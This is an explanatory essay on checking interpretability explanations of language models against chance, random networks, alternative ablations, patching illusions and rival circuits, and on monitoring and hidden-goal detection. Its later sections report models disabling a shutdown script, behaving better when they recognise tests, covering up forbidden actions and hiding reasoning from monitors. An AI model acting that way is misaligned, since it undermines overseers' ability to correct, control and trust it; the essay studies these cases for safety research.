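Suppose a researcher has traced "does" in the athlete sentence to 200 neurons that pass the tests for faithfulness and completeness. The explanation could still be wrong, because a search through millions of candidates can find a set that passes by chance.

Neuroscientists got a famous warning about chance matches in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Some spots matched by luck because the researchers had tested so many.

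*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random parameters. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could partly tell positive reviews from negative ones, although the network had not been trained.

The usual correction for running many tests would remove the correlations. Without it, checking 2.75 million neuron activations against an irrelevant property at the standard 5% threshold would give about 138,000 false matches. The probe, however, found real information, because random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains. Its success doesn't show that the network works out whether a review is positive.

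### New prompts and random units

The simplest check is to test the explanation on prompts that were not used to choose the units. Units that scored highest on one set of prompts did so partly by luck, so a small drop in score on new prompts is normal. A large drop means the search fitted quirks of the original prompts, as with the circuits that chose "her" by taking the opposite of the second name's gender.

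The new prompts should differ from the original in ways that should not matter according to the explanation. For the athlete sentence, a researcher could change the nouns, lengthen the inner clause or drop the word "that". If the explanation fails on one of these variants, it may still be right about the original sentence, because the model may process the two differently. The researcher then has to limit the claim to sentences like the original.

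Next, the researcher can compare the 200 neurons with random sets of 200. The random sets should come from the same layers and positions and have similar average activations. Otherwise they will consist largely of neurons that are barely active, which are too easy to beat. The probability of doing this well by chance is then

*p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets).*

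If none of 20 random sets does as well as the chosen set, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 random sets, or about ten seconds for one prompt at 100 runs per second. If many random sets do as well, the result depends on how much of the model is left running rather than on which neurons are in the set.

### Repeating the search in an untrained network

To check whether the method finds something the model learned, researchers can run the whole procedure on a network with the same design but random parameters. The explanation fails if the results look nearly as good there. This check is needed even if the method outperforms random units.

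*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists many methods that have failed this way. Maps of which parts of an input matter can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's parameters. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and circuit searches have produced explanations of random networks. Comparing probe results with those from a random network eliminated some apparent discoveries and made others much smaller.

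An untrained model has hardly any preference between "does" and "do", so the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. It is better to search for a circuit that explains whichever verb the model happens to favour, and then compare the size of the circuit and the raw change in the logit difference.

Researchers can also randomise the parameters of just one layer, which tests whether the result depends on what that layer learned. Using a copy of the model from early in training tests whether the mechanism was there before the model could do the task. Shuffling the labels on the examples tests whether a probe is fitting noise. Several of these tests need no retraining and take one run or less. Passing them is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a method can distinguish a trained network from a random one and still explain the trained one incorrectly.

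### Changing the ablation

Many circuits work only with the kind of ablation that researchers used to find them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that circuits found by patching typically stop working when everything outside them is set to zero. Patching leaves a lot of useful information in place. For example, if the activations outside the circuit come from "The athletes that the managers like", they still carry the information that a verb comes next.

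This is a flaw if the researcher claims that the circuit produces "does" by itself, but not if the question was only why the verb was singular. Zero ablation also gives later layers unnatural inputs, so failing only the zero-ablation test is weak evidence against an explanation. It is more worrying if the important units change when the researcher replaces activations with values from a counterfactual prompt instead of averages.

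### Patches that open an unused path

Researchers sometimes patch a direction (a weighted combination of many activations) instead of a whole unit. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose the state at "like" has three numbers. The first, *a*, records whether the subject is singular (1) or plural (−1), but no later part uses it. The second, *b*, is always 0, although later parts would respond strongly if it changed. The third, *c*, also records the subject's number, and the model uses it to choose the verb:

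*preference for "does" = 2b + c.*

A researcher then patches the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally. Their sum is 1 for the singular prompt and −1 for the plural one, so the patch lowers each by 1.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Preference for "does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural prompt | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Singular prompt after the patch | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

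The patch fully reproduces the plural result, so the model seems to store the subject's number along that direction. But the effect came entirely through *b*, which never changes in normal use, and the patch didn't change *c*.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences, and in tests of factual recall. They suggested that this helps explain Hase and colleagues' finding that researchers can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it.

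Patching the two parts of the direction separately can reveal the problem. In the example, patching *a* alone or *b* alone doesn't change the answer, but patching *c* alone does.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the 2023 definition can count even sensible explanations as illusions, so the test can reject good ones. They also blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection is reasonable, because a model may spread information over many numbers, including some that later layers don't use. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion, but it is a reason to look for another place where the model carries the information.

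### Writing the prediction first

Researchers should write down what they expect before they intervene, because a story that fits a result is easy to find afterwards. The most useful predictions are ones that would probably be wrong if the explanation were wrong. If a result has a 90% chance under the explanation and a 45% chance under its rivals, observing it doubles the odds in favour of the explanation. If the chance under the rivals is 1%, observing it multiplies the odds by 90.

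Predicting that an intervention will change the answer from Austin to Sacramento is a much stronger test than predicting only that the answer will change, because almost any strong intervention can change the answer. For the athlete sentence, a researcher who thinks that certain neurons represent a plural subject could predict that activating them will also make the model favour "are" over "is" and "have" over "has", without changing the tense. If the tense changes too, the neurons do something broader, or the intervention has damaged the model.

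*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends predictions about what the model will do over claims about its features. For example, a researcher can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. Because this test uses an ordinary prompt, it avoids the unnatural mixtures of activations that patching creates.

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for claims about a model's workings to be reproducible as well as falsifiable. A prediction made in advance makes a claim falsifiable. To check that the claim is reproducible, someone else should repeat the search from a different random starting point and without knowing the original result. If they find different units, the original list depended on the search as well as the model.

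### Looking for a rival circuit

Two very different explanations of the same behavior can both pass all of these checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and as small as possible.

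Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in language models. Their main experiments used GPT-2 on the John and Mary sentences. They learned a mask over the connections between attention heads and MLP layers, setting every connection outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections:

*total penalty = task errors + circuit size + what the rest can still do + overlap with earlier circuits.*

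Each term has a weight that sets its importance. The search found two circuits, A and B, and both output the right name every time.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that were in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is small, but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share, given that GPT-2 has about 32,500 such connections.

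The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits, and the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three connections. None of the three was essential, because the search still found good circuits after the researchers removed any one of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally performs the task through many partly redundant mechanisms, which they distinguish from self-repair. They also conclude that a circuit is one of many valid accounts.

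The table gives a reason to doubt that A and B are independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing between the two names. B must therefore depend on the 96 shared connections, or work only when most of the rest of the model is switched off. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy, small size and completeness don't identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the intact model runs both circuits side by side.

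The same doubt applies to the three-connection circuit. Its accuracy depends only on which of two names gets the higher score, and searches of this kind can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

When a rival explanation passes the same tests, the researcher should look for an intervention on which the two explanations disagree. Suppose the subject's number goes straight from "athlete" to "like" in one explanation but goes through "that" in the other. Patching the state at "that" in the intact model would help decide between them. If no available test separates them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

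### The case for partial explanations

Few explanations will pass every check, and none of the methods gives a complete account of a large model, so researchers have to decide when to stop. Two of the leading teams now aim for explanations that are good enough for a particular task.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they now judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete problem, and that they try the simplest methods first. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measuring the reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a smaller error would let them do. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

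One such problem was why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

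Their other main example did require access to activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an activation pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised tests.

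Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so researchers need to find out what caused this behaviour. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text a less reliable guide to how they reached an answer.

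### The case for seeking complete ones

Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than most researchers assumed. If neurons are already legible, researchers can study the network directly instead of an imperfect copy, and AI agents can run large numbers of experiments. Cammarata reports mostly understanding an improved version of the image model InceptionV1 and finding versions of it legible across a 300-fold range of sizes. Preliminary work on language models with up to trillions of parameters gave results similar to those for Qwen3-32B.

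Using neurons as the units of explanation avoids reconstruction error, because neurons need no reconstruction. Self-repair and long generated texts remain difficult to handle. Knowing what every neuron responds to also wouldn't explain how the neurons combined to produce one output.

Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict the benefits of the most important discoveries, citing Newton and Darwin. Someone who considers only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years would miss such discoveries. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements.

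*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the task-driven approach measures success. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are judged against methods that skip that work. The research that continues is then whatever scored well, even if it explained little.

Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop. They call it one bet among several and think it, too, should have to show results on practical tasks. But practical tasks don't protect against false discoveries if researchers don't compare their results with chance.

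### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether a partial explanation can rule out hidden causes. Even if a researcher shows that 200 neurons produced a lie, something else in the model might have produced it without them. People who want complete explanations hope that a full account would settle this. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says models are too complex and messy for researchers ever to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. If he is right, a researcher who finds no hidden cause can only say how likely the search was to find one if one existed.

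Researchers also disagree about whether simpler methods work as well. The Gemini and Sonnet examples suggest they often do, but in both cases the researchers already knew which behaviour to investigate. Nanda and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal deliberately trained into a model.

Since they wrote, finding no problem in a model's written reasoning has also become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Trying simple methods first is still sensible because they take so little time.

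### How much evidence is enough

For debugging, a partial explanation is good enough if it leads to a fix that works on new prompts and doesn't cause other problems. The fix tests the part of the explanation that matters, so there is little need to rule out every rival circuit. However, as with edits to stored facts, a successful fix doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

For monitoring, measured error rates matter more than a causal explanation. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many alarms people can check. The monitor should also outperform a simple monitor that reads the text, and developers should retest it whenever the model changes. Causal tests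 are still useful, because a signal that the model doesn't use could disappear while the harmful behaviour continues.

A claim that something is absent needs the most evidence. Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found the thing had it been there. Researchers can measure this by training hidden goals into models and asking colleagues who don't know the goals to look for them. Suppose they find eight out of ten, and never report a goal that isn't there. If they thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a hidden goal, an empty search should lower it to

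*(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022,*

or about 2%. This assumes that a real hidden goal would be as easy to find as the planted ones, which may be false if training has taught the model to conceal it.

Narrower claims are easier to support. To test the claim that layer 20's neurons played no part in choosing "does", a researcher can ablate them all at once and check that the logit difference stays the same. The researcher should repeat the test in both patching directions and with suspected backups frozen. Extending the claim to other sentences takes many more tests. If the neurons have no effect on any of 3,000 randomly chosen sentences, the researcher can be 95% confident that they matter in fewer than about one in 1,000 sentences of that kind.
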